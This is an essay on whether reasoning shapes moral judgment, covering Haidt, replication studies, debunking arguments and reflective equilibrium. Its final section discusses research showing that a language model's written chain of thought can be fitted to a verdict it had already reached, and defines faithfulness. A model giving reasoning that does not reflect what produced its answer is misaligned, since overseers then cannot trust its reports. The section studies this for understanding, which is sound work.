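Reasons could affect moral judgment in two ways. Someone who invents reasons for her verdicts might still change a verdict when she hears a good reason against it. Over a longer period, her past reasoning may also have shaped the intuitions she has now. Each effect needs its own evidence. For example, a man whom nobody can argue out of his views in a conversation may hold them because an argument convinced him years earlier.

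### A defence of Julie and Mark

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, looked for the quicker effect in a case where Haidt would least expect it. They had 142 people from Harvard's volunteer pool read the siblings' story and then an argument that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong.

Half of the participants read a strong argument, that people evolved an aversion to incest because inbreeding causes birth defects, and that contraception removes this danger. The others read a weak argument, that if Julie and Mark make love, there is more love in the world. Some participants rated the siblings' behaviour immediately, and others had to wait two minutes first.

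The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had the two minutes to think. This combined effect of argument and time was small (partial η² = .04, meaning it explained about 4% of the variation not due to the argument or the time separately), but it is the pattern we'd expect from reasoning. If people only needed time for their disgust to fade, waiting should have helped the weak argument too. Haidt discussed the result in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) and accepted that people can listen to reason when somebody makes them stop and think, though he thinks this rarely happens in ordinary life.

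The result has not held up well. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with Czech students and reported the results in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, which shares its main title with the original paper. In the first attempt, described in their report *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno read the translated story on their phones after lectures. The sample size gave about a 90% chance of detecting an effect three quarters the size of the original.

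On a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), students who answered immediately gave an average rating of 2.37 after the weak argument and 2.52 after the strong one. Among those who waited, the averages were 2.23 and 2.37. The strong argument's advantage was about the same with and without time to think, and was not statistically significant in either case. In the second attempt, with 717 students, the strong argument did slightly better than the weak one, but time to think again made no difference.

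Herec and colleagues conclude that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the sample or the setting. Their students judged the siblings much more harshly than the Harvard participants had, and 121 of the 347 gave the lowest possible rating. People with such firm views may need more than a one-paragraph argument and two minutes of thought to change their judgment.

These experiments also show less about reasoning than they seem to. Every participant read some defence of the siblings, so we can't tell whether the two arguments changed people's judgments equally or not at all. The strong argument also addresses only the worry about birth defects. In interviews by Royzman and colleagues, nearly all the students who condemned the siblings doubted that the relationship would survive unharmed. A reader with that doubt can follow the argument and keep her verdict without ignoring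 reasons, because the argument doesn't address her own reason for condemning the siblings.

### Making people more reflective

In another experiment, Paxton, Ungar and Greene tried to make people reflect without giving them an argument. Participants rated sacrifices in three dilemmas, including the footbridge and the crying baby, either before or after taking the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test consists of puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

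People who had done the puzzles first found the sacrifices more acceptable, rating them 3.77 out of 7 rather than 3.25. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, describes three earlier attempts to repeat this result. Fereday (2019) found ratings of 3.54 for people who did the puzzles first and 3.66 for the others, but most participants already knew the puzzles, so the puzzles may not have made them reflect. Attie and Knobe (2017) found corresponding ratings of 3.19 and 2.99 among about 300 people, a difference that was not significant. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but the test Pereira reports included only about 17 people.

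In the original experiment, among people who did the puzzles first, those who solved more of them approved of more sacrifice (r = .39). This doesn't show that they overrode a first reaction, because reflective people may have different first reactions. *Why Does the Cognitive Reflection Test (Sometimes) Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* suggests that any differences between reflective and intuitive people may exist from the outset of a judgment.

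The same question arises about *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014), which asked American adults whether various acts were moral violations. Some acts were harmful, such as fraud, and others hurt nobody, such as wearing pajamas to work or sex between adult siblings. People who did better on the puzzles tended to say that only the harmful acts were wrong whatever society thinks of them. They may have reasoned about each act during the study, or they may have decided long ago that harmless acts aren't immoral and had no feeling to overcome.

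### How often people change their minds

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, asked the same people to choose twice, whereas the experiments described so far compared groups. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. They then chose again.

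People who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than people who saw only supporting ones. But the difference was consistently small, and most people kept their first choice whatever they read. Their first choice predicted their final choice far better than the reasons they read did. People also rated the reasons for their own side as better, even when they said they had reached their first choice by deliberating.

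That last finding is good evidence for the biased reasoning Haidt describes. The low rate of change is harder to interpret. A moral dilemma has serious considerations on both sides, and someone who has already weighed them learns nothing when a researcher repeats the ones she found weaker. If she is consistent, she should give the same answer. We would learn more by giving her new reasons, or reasons that undermined something she had relied on.

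Evidence also suggests that people revise some judgments just because they stop to think. Cushman and colleagues cite work by Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom (2003) on harm caused in an unusual way. Suppose a man shoots at his rival and misses, but the noise makes the rival step back off a cliff. People tend to blame such a man less than one whose bullet hits, although both wanted to kill and both caused a death. Participants showed this difference when they went by their gut feelings, but not when the researchers asked for a rational judgment. They may have been reporting what they thought a rational person would say, but they could evidently see that the unusual way the rival died was a poor reason to blame his killer less.

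### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Real arguments about morality take longer than a laboratory session and often concern everyday behavior. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied such arguments in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes to read a philosophical article about either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. Students could also watch a related video, and then discussed their topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant.

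In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. Some students might have given the answer they thought their teachers wanted, but the researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the group that studied charity.

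Compared with the siblings' story, this is better evidence that teaching someone an argument can change her moral judgment, and the change went against both a habit and the students' convenience. The effect was modest, since most students in the meat group still didn't agree with the statement. Its cause is also unclear, because the students got the article, the video and the discussion together. Hearing classmates condemn factory farming, which Haidt would call social persuasion, may have influenced them as much as the argument did.

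*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), a follow-up study, partly separated these influences. All 730 students read and discussed James Rachels's *The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism*, but only half watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it, and the film had no detectable effect on agreement. Meat purchases fell again, though the comparison group this time was students who hadn't taken the class, rather than a randomly chosen group. The drop may have been larger among students who saw the film.

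If arguments changed minds only through vivid images, the film should have helped. Haidt could answer that Rachels's article was enough to make readers feel sorry for the animals, and that this is how his reasoned persuasion link is supposed to work. This is plausible, because it's hard to argue that an animal suffers without prompting some sympathy for it. But it leaves the two sides less to disagree about. The article gives suffering as its reason, and if students condemn factory farming because that suffering now moves them, the reason has changed their judgment with the help of a feeling.

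### Reasoning that becomes intuition

In *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, a comment on Haidt's article, Pizarro and Bloom (2003) made the best-known case that reasoning can change moral judgments slowly. They accepted that many moral judgments are fast and automatic, but argued that earlier reasoning shapes the intuitions behind them. People can change what they feel about a situation by deliberately looking at it from someone else's point of view. They can also choose what to expose themselves to. For example, someone who decides she cares too little about homeless people can volunteer at a shelter, and a year later she may feel indignant without having to think. Pizarro and Bloom added that, outside the laboratory, people often do reason about the hard choices they face.

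In his reply, *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks* (2003), Haidt accepted that people can educate their intuitions in this way but doubted that they often do so by private reasoning. He also thought that agonising choices are a poor guide to everyday judgment, because they are the cases where intuitions conflict. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often this happens. His concession still means that the absence of reasoning just before a verdict can't show that reasoning played no part in it.

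The philosopher Hanno Sauer built a rationalist theory around that point. In *Educated Intuitions* (2012), he argued that moral judgments are both automatic and based on reason. In his view, reasoning influences judgment mainly by forming, maintaining and correcting the intuitions people later rely on. This lets him accept that most reasons come after the verdict. If someone notices that she has defended a snap judgment badly, the embarrassment may change how she reacts next time, so post hoc reasoning about one case would help shape her judgment of the next.

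The idea that people can train their moral reactions is old. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, describes Aristotle's view that acting well requires correct perception, the ability to see what matters morally in a situation and respond appropriately. This ability takes knowledge of moral principles and the right emotional capacities. Someone who has to work out each time that a crying child needs comfort does not fully have it.

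Sauer's theory is that reasoning can educate our intuitions, but it doesn't establish how many of them have been educated this way, and most may not have been. Children, for example, learn to be disgusted by incest long before they can discuss it, and few adults ever reconsider whether it is wrong.

### Learning without reasoning

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks intuitions can be intelligent even if nobody ever reasoned about them. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) summarises his 2017 account, in which people learn about morality with the same general abilities they use to learn about anything else. Experience gives them expectations about how others behave, what their actions lead to and how good or bad the results will be. In a new case, they use these expectations to quickly model the situation, the people in it and the likely outcome, and their intuition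 depends on that model. Railton calls this causal-evaluative modelling.

Railton tried to show that intuitions respond to more than body counts and physical force. He gave his ethics students several new dilemmas in which someone could save five people at the cost of one:

- In Wave, you wave to five workers on a trolley track so that they step aside to safety. Another worker sees you wave and steps onto the track, where the trolley kills him.
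- In Beckon, you beckon to a large man, who steps onto the track. The trolley kills him, and his body stops it before it reaches the five.
- In Bus, you push a large man into a suicide bomber. Both die on the pavement, but the passengers on the bus survive.

Of Railton's students, 87% approved of waving but only 42% approved of beckoning, although neither involves touching anyone. Most also approved of the push in Bus, which takes as much force as the push from the footbridge. Railton thought the students were imagining what kind of person would do each thing. When asked about a roommate, 79% said they would trust the roommate less for beckoning, while 68% said waving would not change their trust.

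McHugh and colleagues point out that the largest of these samples had 45 people and that Wave and Beckon differ in more than the gesture. The man's death is a means of stopping the trolley in Beckon but a side effect in Wave. They therefore wrote two more versions, one in which waving kills the man as a means and one in which beckoning kills him as a side effect. They presented all four versions to 305 students at the University of Limerick in a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the design before the main study began.

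The gesture made no difference to whether students would act (p = .953), but it made a large difference whether the death was a means or a side effect. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), students rated the act at 3.22 when the death was a means and 5.02 when it was a side effect. They also had less trust in a friend, partner or politician who did it when the death was a means. The study as a whole also found that direct physical force matters.

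So the contrast between Wave and Beckon doesn't support the idea that people react to the treachery of an inviting gesture. But Railton's general account could still be right, as McHugh and colleagues acknowledge, because a model of the situation could easily include whether someone dies as a means. That flexibility is also a weakness, because if intuitions may respond to any feature of a case, almost no pattern of answers to trolley stories can count against the theory. The ratings also don't show that distrust of the agent produced the verdicts, since people may distrust someone because they think he did wrong.

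The experiments also don't test Railton's claims about learning. To test those claims, researchers would have to change what people experience and see whether their intuitions change too.

### Moral judgment as categorisation

McHugh and three colleagues proposed an account in 2022 that covers intuitions learned with and without reasoning. On this account, calling an act wrong is like calling an object a chair. People get quick at it with practice, until it takes no thought.

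People often learn a category without naming it. In an example from McHugh and colleagues, your coworker Sam tells you something that Alex told him in confidence. You feel uncomfortable, change the subject and decide to be careful about what you tell Sam. You haven't said or even consciously thought that Sam did wrong, but you have treated his act as wrong, and this makes you quicker to treat such an act as wrong again.

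People can also begin with a rule they have thought about. Each time they apply it, they practise putting acts of that kind into the category, and after enough practice in different settings they no longer need the rule. McHugh and colleagues cite Pizarro and Bloom for this possibility. Emotions can come to play a part in either case. If someone usually feels disgusted by a certain kind of act, the disgust may later prompt her to classify something as wrong.

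This gives a simple explanation of dumbfounding. We would expect people to be dumbfounded about verdicts they learned by treating acts as wrong without discussing why. Taboos are the obvious examples because people avoid talking about them. In January 2016, a committee of the Scottish Parliament received a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults and rejected it in less than a minute, without debate. Someone who has only seen the question handled this way has had plenty of practice in condemning incest without having to explain what is wrong with it.

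The account also predicts dumbfounding outside Western countries and for acts that aren't taboo. The rates from China, India and the Middle East fit this, but they are a weak test because the researchers didn't measure how participants had learned their verdicts. A better test would check whether people who have often had to discuss a particular kind of act are dumbfounded less than people who haven't, as the account predicts.

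Even that result wouldn't show that discussion had produced anyone's verdict, because Haidt would also expect people who have argued about incest to have more arguments ready. The account explains why someone may lack reasons for an intuition, but a person with many reasons may have learned the intuition by habit and collected the reasons afterwards.

### Lying to a patient

Leila, a junior doctor, hears a consultant tell a dying man that his scan looks fine, so that he can enjoy a holiday with his family. At first she thinks this is kind. That evening she reasons that the man has to decide whether to spend his savings, make peace with his brother and accept more treatment, and that he will now make these decisions based on something false. She concludes that doctors shouldn't lie to patients about their condition.

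Over the next year, Leila consciously applies this rule whenever a case comes up. Six years later, she hears a colleague tell a woman that her biopsy is "just routine," although he strongly suspects cancer. Leila immediately thinks he shouldn't have said it.

By Haidt's definition, this last judgment is an intuition, because Leila isn't aware of any steps that led to it. If intuitionism is a claim about what happens in people's minds just before they judge, her reaction is an example in its favour.

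Rationalism, however, also covers judgments that result from reasons a person already holds. Whether Leila's reaction qualifies depends on whether her old reason still influences it. Her colleague Tom reacts just as fast, and nobody on the ward could tell their reactions apart. But he learned his from a supervisor who snapped at him whenever he wasn't fully honest, and he has never thought about why lying to patients is wrong.

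A different case might show whether Leila's concern for patients' decisions still guides her intuition. A man with advanced dementia keeps asking where his wife is. She died years ago, but a nurse tells him that she is out shopping. He has no decision to make that depends on the truth, and he will forget the answer within ten minutes, so Leila's reason for condemning the consultant hardly applies. If she has little or no objection to what the nurse said, and had never considered such a case before, that concern is probably still guiding her intuition. If she objects as strongly as ever, her reaction came from reasoning but has become a habit much like Tom's, which no longer responds to the reason behind it.

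Leila's reaction therefore supports intuitionism about how she reaches the verdict in the moment. If it weakens in the dementia case, it also supports rationalism about what the verdict depends on. Her reaction challenges Haidt's claim that private reasoning seldom changes people's own judgments, because one evening of thinking may have changed hundreds of her judgments.

Haidt has two replies. Leila may have pictured the dying man with his brother, felt sorry for him, and only then constructed her argument, in which case her intuition came from an earlier one through what Haidt calls private reflection. Or she may have reasoned her way to the rule, but few people ever do this. The example can't rule out either reply. The teaching experiments don't settle the matter either, because they measured what students thought and what they bought for lunch, but not whether the students who were convinced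 by the argument later came to see a burger as wrong without having to think about it.

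## Does a quick or rationalised judgment deserve less trust?

A quick verdict like Leila's can rest on good thinking, so speed alone is no reason to distrust it. A more serious worry is that whatever produced a verdict may have nothing to do with whether the act was wrong. For Julie and Mark, the argument goes like this:

1. People condemn the siblings because of an aversion to incest.
2. That aversion doesn't track moral truth, so people would feel it whether or not the siblings did wrong.
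3. Nothing else supports the verdict.
4. So people have no good reason to believe that the siblings did wrong.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. There are similar arguments about colour, free will and religion, and Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds that they all move from a claim about what explains a belief to a negative assessment of it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls a process "off track" if it doesn't track the truth. Flipping a coin is one such process. Someone who learns that she formed a belief this way should give it up unless she has other support for it, even though it may happen to be true.

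The argument can therefore only show that people aren't justified in believing the siblings did something wrong, not that the siblings did nothing wrong. People who approve of the siblings may have formed their view by an equally poor process.

Rationalisation matters for premise 3. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, Marx might later have found good reasons for his views and kept them on that basis. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, in which off-track influences also shape the search for reasons. Reasons found that way can still be good, so we have to examine them, but merely having them shouldn't reassure the person who found them. In the Swedish survey with the glued slips, many people argued fluently for the opposite of their original answers. A better test of a reason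 is whether it would convince someone who didn't already accept the verdict.

### Singer and Greene

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, accepts Haidt's conclusion from the siblings' story and asks where such intuitions come from. For most of our evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Singer thinks we inherited an emotional response to this kind of violence, which the footbridge case triggers and the switch case doesn't. He argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or only became possible in the last two hundred years. He concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a principle that justifies treating the two cases differently, and that we should push the man, since one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

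Singer knows that nobody can derive moral conclusions from evolution, and he criticises writers who try. He argues that evolution explains why we have these intuitions without giving us any reason to think they are correct.

Singer relied partly on Greene's finding that people who approve of the push take longer to answer, but that finding turned out to be an artefact. Greene has also changed his mind about where the response to the push comes from, and in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) he attributes it mainly to learning over a person's lifetime. This weakens Singer's account of the response's origin more than it weakens his argument, because a learned response can also be unreliable.

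Greene's advice is more limited than Singer's. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient. He thinks good moral judgment requires both. We can generally trust our intuitions in everyday dealings with other people. But some problems are unfamiliar, meaning that neither evolution, culture nor personal experience has prepared us for them. Greene (2015) argues that it would be "a cognitive miracle" if our instincts about these problems were reliably good, so we should depend more on conscious reasoning.

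Greene's advice about unfamiliar problems is sensible but hard to apply. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, questions whether we can classify moral problems as unfamiliar at all. Sex between siblings is a very old problem, while reliable contraception is new, so Julie and Mark's case is familiar in one respect and unfamiliar in another. Greene also expects conscious reasoning to favour the verdicts that save the most lives, but the experiments with deadlines and distraction suggest that giving people more chance to think has little effect on how often they reach those verdicts. We could therefore accept his advice without becoming more utilitarian.

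### Is the aversion to incest off track?

The usual evolutionary explanation of the aversion is that children of close relatives are more likely to inherit serious disorders, so people who avoided sex with their siblings left more healthy descendants. Leda Cosmides and other evolutionary psychologists hold that the mind contains systems that evolved to solve such problems of survival and reproduction. People can't see who shares their genes, so a system for avoiding incest would need a cue. Cosmides and her fellow psychologists Debra Lieberman and John Tooby have investigated whether living together in childhood is one. On this hypothesis, the longer a girl shares a home with a boy, the stronger her later aversion to sex with him, and this also makes her condemn incest between other people more strongly.

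If they are right, the verdict on Julie and Mark depends partly on something irrelevant. Suppose a woman who grew up with a brother condemns the siblings more harshly than an only child does, for that reason alone. The number of years she lived with her brother has no bearing on whether what Julie and Mark did was wrong.

The aversion to incest may still be partly reliable, because it steers people away from something that can seriously harm children, and that harm matters morally. Natural selection favoured the aversion because it helped people reproduce, not because incest is wrong, but an aversion to a usually harmful act can still be a good guide. Greene similarly points out that animals with an innate fear of their predators benefit from lessons their ancestors learned by trial and error.

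Growing up together may also matter morally in itself. A brother and sister raised in the same home usually have a family relationship that sex could damage, whereas siblings separated at birth have no such relationship. Greene reports that Railton, making much the same point as Jacobson, says Julie and Mark were playing Russian roulette with their relationship.

However, the story is designed to remove the harms that make the aversion to incest useful. Greene argues that unusual hypothetical cases often break the normal connection between an act and its consequences, so intuitions give "the right answers to the wrong questions." The aversion evolved long before modern contraception, so we can't expect Mark's use of a condom to remove it.

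In *The Difficulty of Understanding Complexity and Simplicity in Moral Psychological Description*, Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2021) object that the story's all-knowing narrator simply announces that the siblings enjoyed themselves and grew closer. In real life, we would want to know who says so and how they know. To show how much a summary can leave out, they imagine a Julie and Mark who are friends rather than siblings. The morning after they have sex, Mark suggests not doing it again. Julie agrees, but she had been hoping he would want more than friendship.

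So premise 2 is much more plausible for some questions than for others. The aversion is reasonable evidence that the siblings shouldn't have gone ahead, given what they could know that evening. But if we ask whether there was anything wrong with the act apart from its risks and consequences, the fact that incest is usually harmful gives us no reason to trust the aversion.

### A moral premise that brain scans can't supply

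Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects to Singer and Greene's use of brain research to discredit the verdict against pushing the man. He first rejects some tempting arguments. One is that emotion produced the verdict, which is no objection without a reason to think emotions unreliable. Another is that emotional responses are crude mental shortcuts. Psychologists can show that a shortcut in reasoning about probability leads to mistakes because they can calculate the right answer, but in ethics people disagree about what the right answer is. A third is that the verdict is a product of evolution, but the judgment that five deaths are worse than one presumably is too.

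In what Berker thinks is the best version of the argument, people reject the push because it is up close and personal, which is morally irrelevant, so we should discount their verdict. But the claim that closeness is irrelevant is a moral judgment, and no brain scan supports it. The argument would be just as strong if emotion had nothing to do with the verdict, so the neuroscience contributes nothing. Singer accepts that his conclusion needs a moral argument as well as Greene's data, but Berker thinks any support for it comes from the moral argument alone.

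The premise is also less obvious once we know what people are responding to. Berker describes a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable to swing them to safety, but it will crush a bystander. This is a violent way to kill someone at close range, yet Kamm judges it permissible. In the Limerick study of waving and beckoning, whether a death was a means or a side effect made a large difference to people's judgments. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally, so showing that people respond to it doesn't debunk their verdicts.

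But psychology can still help when the moral premise is uncontroversial and the influence is unexpected. It took experiments to show that a victim's name influenced liberal students' judgments and that the order of two stories influenced philosophers', and everyone agrees that neither should matter. Berker's objection therefore works against the claim that brain scans favour utilitarianism, but not against every use of psychology to correct moral judgment. He allows that neuroscience can suggest where to look for the features people respond to.

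The same distinction applies to incest. Uncontroversially, the childhood of the person judging has no bearing on whether Julie and Mark did wrong. But a debunker who calls the verdict unreliable because it depends on their being siblings is assuming that kinship doesn't matter when nobody gets hurt, which people who condemn them deny.

### How far does the debunking spread?

Kahane argues that anyone who uses evolution to debunk a few intuitions will find it hard to avoid debunking many others. Evolution also helps explain why people care about their own future, love their children and think pain is bad. If evolutionary influence discredits the verdict on incest, it seems to discredit these attitudes too. In that case, the debunker can't argue that only harm makes an act wrong, because the belief that harm is bad has the same sort of origin.

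Singer tries to exempt the belief that five deaths are worse than one. He calls it a rational intuition, and argues that natural selection would not have favoured concern for human beings in general. Kahane replies that impartial concern extends the concern we evolved to have for family and friends, and is suspect if that concern is. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own backyard, and is told that he should count all the grass in the world because his backyard isn't special. If counting grass is pointless, extending the count doesn't make it worthwhile.

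Debunkers can resist scepticism about all our values by denying that evolution explains them equally well. People's values vary a great deal within and between cultures, which is hard to explain by evolution alone. Kahane accepts that we might then lose confidence in each belief only in proportion to how much evolution influenced it. But he doubts that this would spare utilitarianism while undermining everything else.

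A safer approach is to identify a specific fault. The aversion to incest, for example, doesn't change when the couple uses contraception, which gives us a reason to distrust it in the siblings' case. This argument doesn't depend on the claim that everything evolution influenced is unreliable, so it gives us no reason to doubt that pain is bad.

Kahane also points out that these arguments assume that moral truth is independent of what people value. Haidt and Björklund reject this assumption, holding that moral facts exist only relative to a community. If a community's deepest attitudes partly determine what is wrong there, an intuition absorbed from that community may be a fairly reliable guide to the moral facts. On that view, dumbfounding would be a weak reason to distrust the verdict on Julie and Mark.

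The philosopher Joshua May defends ordinary moral thinking in his 2018 book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*. He argues that sweeping debunking arguments face a dilemma, because they need an influence that is both a major cause of people's moral beliefs and a bad basis for them, and the influences psychologists have found are rarely both. In the disgust experiments, a nasty smell would be a bad basis for a moral judgment, but it has little or no effect. People's judgments in the trolley experiments depend heavily on whether someone dies as a means or a side effect, which may well be a good basis for them.

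Singer could reply that caring much more about people nearby than about people far away is both a major influence on our judgments and a bad one, but whether it is bad is a disputed moral question. Debunkers could also reply that several small distortions could add up. That may be true of a particular person or topic, but they would have to show it case by case. May's dilemma is therefore a good defence of moral judgment in general, but a weaker defence of any one verdict.

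### Having a reason without being able to state it

Suppose a chess master glances at a position and says that exchanging queens would be a mistake, but can't say why. It would be a mistake because her opponent's pawn would then reach the end of the board and become a queen. Thousands of games have made her sensitive to such dangers. If we moved one piece so that she could stop the pawn, the exchange would no longer look bad to her. Her judgment depends on the fact that makes the move bad, so she has a reason in the sense that matters for trusting her.

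Suppose a chess player rejects an exchange by intuition and, when pressed for a reason, says it would expose her king, which is false. She has rationalised, and we should ignore her explanation, but her verdict is as reliable as it was before she explained it. Similarly, a poor explanation of a moral verdict is only weak evidence that the verdict is wrong. The verdict loses one source of support, and we still need to know how good a judge the person is.

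According to Greene, people need two things to learn good intuitions: experience of a sufficiently representative range of cases, and feedback that reflects what matters. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but be useless at ice fishing in Manitoba. If an instructor praises the wrong catch, students will learn to catch the wrong fish and be confident that they are fishing well.

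The chess master gets reliable feedback, because she loses when she judges badly. Moral feedback is less reliable. Someone who betrays a confidence may see how much it hurts her friend, and this teaches her something true. But much of what people learn comes from others' approval and disapproval. If Tom's supervisor had snapped at him for upsetting patients with the truth, he might now feel just as sure that he should lie. Greene thinks this problem is especially serious in public moral disputes, where each side's training may only reinforce their differences.

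### What reflective equilibrium requires

Singer also attacks reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls proposed for testing moral theories. In this method, we start with our considered judgments about cases and look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until the principles and judgments agree.

Suppose a reader condemns Julie and Mark, but also believes that consenting adults do nothing wrong if they harm nobody. She could give up the verdict, or change the principle so that it also forbids taking serious risks with an important relationship for fun. If she changes the principle, she has to apply it to other cases too. Siblings who play high-stakes poker against each other for fun may also put their relationship at risk. If she thinks they do nothing wrong, she needs to explain the difference or revise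 her principle again.

She can also vary the original story. If she would not condemn siblings who were separated at birth and met as adults, her objection probably concerns family relationships rather than shared genes. If she would condemn them just as strongly, danger to a family relationship can't be her whole objection. Even if she can't explain her verdict, she can learn what it depends on and then ask whether that matters morally.

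If she finds no acceptable principle, reflective equilibrium still allows her to keep the verdict as some evidence that her principles are incomplete. But she can't treat it as beyond question, and the more secure the principles it conflicts with, the less confident she should be in the verdict.

Singer objects that the method treats intuitions as data. Scientists have to explain their observations, he argues, but a moral theory is a guide to what we should do, and accepting the best one might mean rejecting all our ordinary intuitions. Norman Daniels's "wide" version of the method answers this objection by taking into account any argument against an intuition, such as evidence about its origin. According to Berker, the philosopher Folke Tersman answers Singer in much the same way. Singer replies that a method this broad is close to vacuous.

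He is right that it no longer favours one kind of moral theory over another. But it still requires the reader to take account of evidence that her aversion doesn't change when contraception is used. It also describes what Singer himself does when he rejects some intuitions because they conflict with a judgment he finds more secure, that one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

### When an unexplained intuition is good evidence

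An intuition that someone can't explain deserves considerable trust when it meets most of these conditions:

- She has experience of similar cases, and learned from what happened to the people involved as well as from others' approval.
- The present case still has the features that made her intuitions reliable in those earlier ones.
- Her verdict changes when morally important facts change, but not when someone changes the names or the order of the stories.
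- People with different backgrounds and interests reach the same verdict independently, or she has a good explanation of why they don't.

Checking these conditions requires some moral judgments, because we have to decide which facts matter. But people who disagree about the verdict can often agree about which facts matter. For example, people who disagree about whether doctors may ever lie can still agree that a patient's need to make decisions matters and that his surname doesn't.

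Leila's reaction to her colleague does well by these standards if it weakens in the dementia case, where the patient has no decision to make. She has years of relevant experience, and her verdict would depend on a fact that matters. Tom may be just as reliable about ordinary patients, but we have less reason to trust his judgment about an unusual one.

The intuition against incest is a good guide for a real brother and sister who are considering sleeping together. They can't know that they will both be glad afterwards, and the many people who would warn them against it are probably right, even if few could say exactly why. The intuition is a much worse guide when a narrator guarantees that nothing bad will happen, because few people, if any, have learned from cases with such a guarantee. Someone who accepts the guarantee and has no other reason to condemn Julie and Mark should be much less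 confident that they did wrong.

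## Do a language model's stated reasons produce its moral verdict?

People usually explain a moral judgment only after making it, so it is hard to tell whether their reasons produced it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write out its reasons before it gives a verdict. Those reasons could then have affected the verdict, though they may not have.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including what it has just written, to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers train a model by having it predict the next token in an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it to give answers people prefer.

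Suppose Ben asks a language model to think step by step about whether Robert did wrong when he cancelled Anna's lift to the airport. The model writes that Robert had promised, that Anna had nobody else to ask, and that Robert's daughter had a high fever, then concludes that he did nothing wrong. The text before the verdict is called a chain of thought. It was part of the model's input when the model produced the verdict, so any sentence in it could have affected the verdict. Developers train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought even if nobody asks for one, often in a separate passage from the final answer.

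If Ben asks the model only for a verdict and then asks why, the explanation can't have influenced the verdict, because the model wrote it afterwards. Like Nora's explanation to her friend, it may still be accurate, or it may only sound like a good reason.

### When the answer comes before the reasoning

Writing the reasons first doesn't prove that the verdict depended on them. By the time the model writes the first word of its reasoning, it has already processed Ben's whole story, and its internal calculations may already make one verdict more likely. The reasoning may then be fitted to that verdict. A person can similarly make up her mind instantly, then argue aloud before she announces her conclusion.

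Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the final answer at many points in the chain of thought. They trained a small program to predict it from the model's internal activity. They also interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately, and they used another language model to check whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer.

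On questions that mainly test recall, the internal activity and the interrupted answers revealed the final answer early, well before a reader of the text could identify it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began close to chance, and in DeepSeek-R1 they then improved at almost the same pace. The difference between easy and hard questions was smaller in GPT-OSS-120B. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as they could confidently predict the answer, they used up to 80% fewer tokens on the recall questions, with similar accuracy, but only 30% fewer on the science questions.

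So the models relied on the written reasoning for hard questions but often didn't need it for easy ones. Few of these questions were about morality, so we can only guess which kind moral dilemmas resemble. The switch case is famous and takes one step of arithmetic, so a model may well settle on an answer before it writes anything. A long and unfamiliar quarrel between friends may be more like the science questions.

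We can't tell whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict just by reading them. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check for "early commitment" in models' reasoning about personal conflicts. A language model skips the opening summary of the story and looks for a verdict in the first third of the remaining analysis. This catches reasoning that openly starts from a verdict, but it would miss a case where the model's internal calculations had settled the verdict before the text carefully weighed both sides.

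### Planting a hint

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. It is separate from the quality of the reasoning, because a chain of thought can include good reasons that had no effect on the answer, or accurately describe a bad reason that did.

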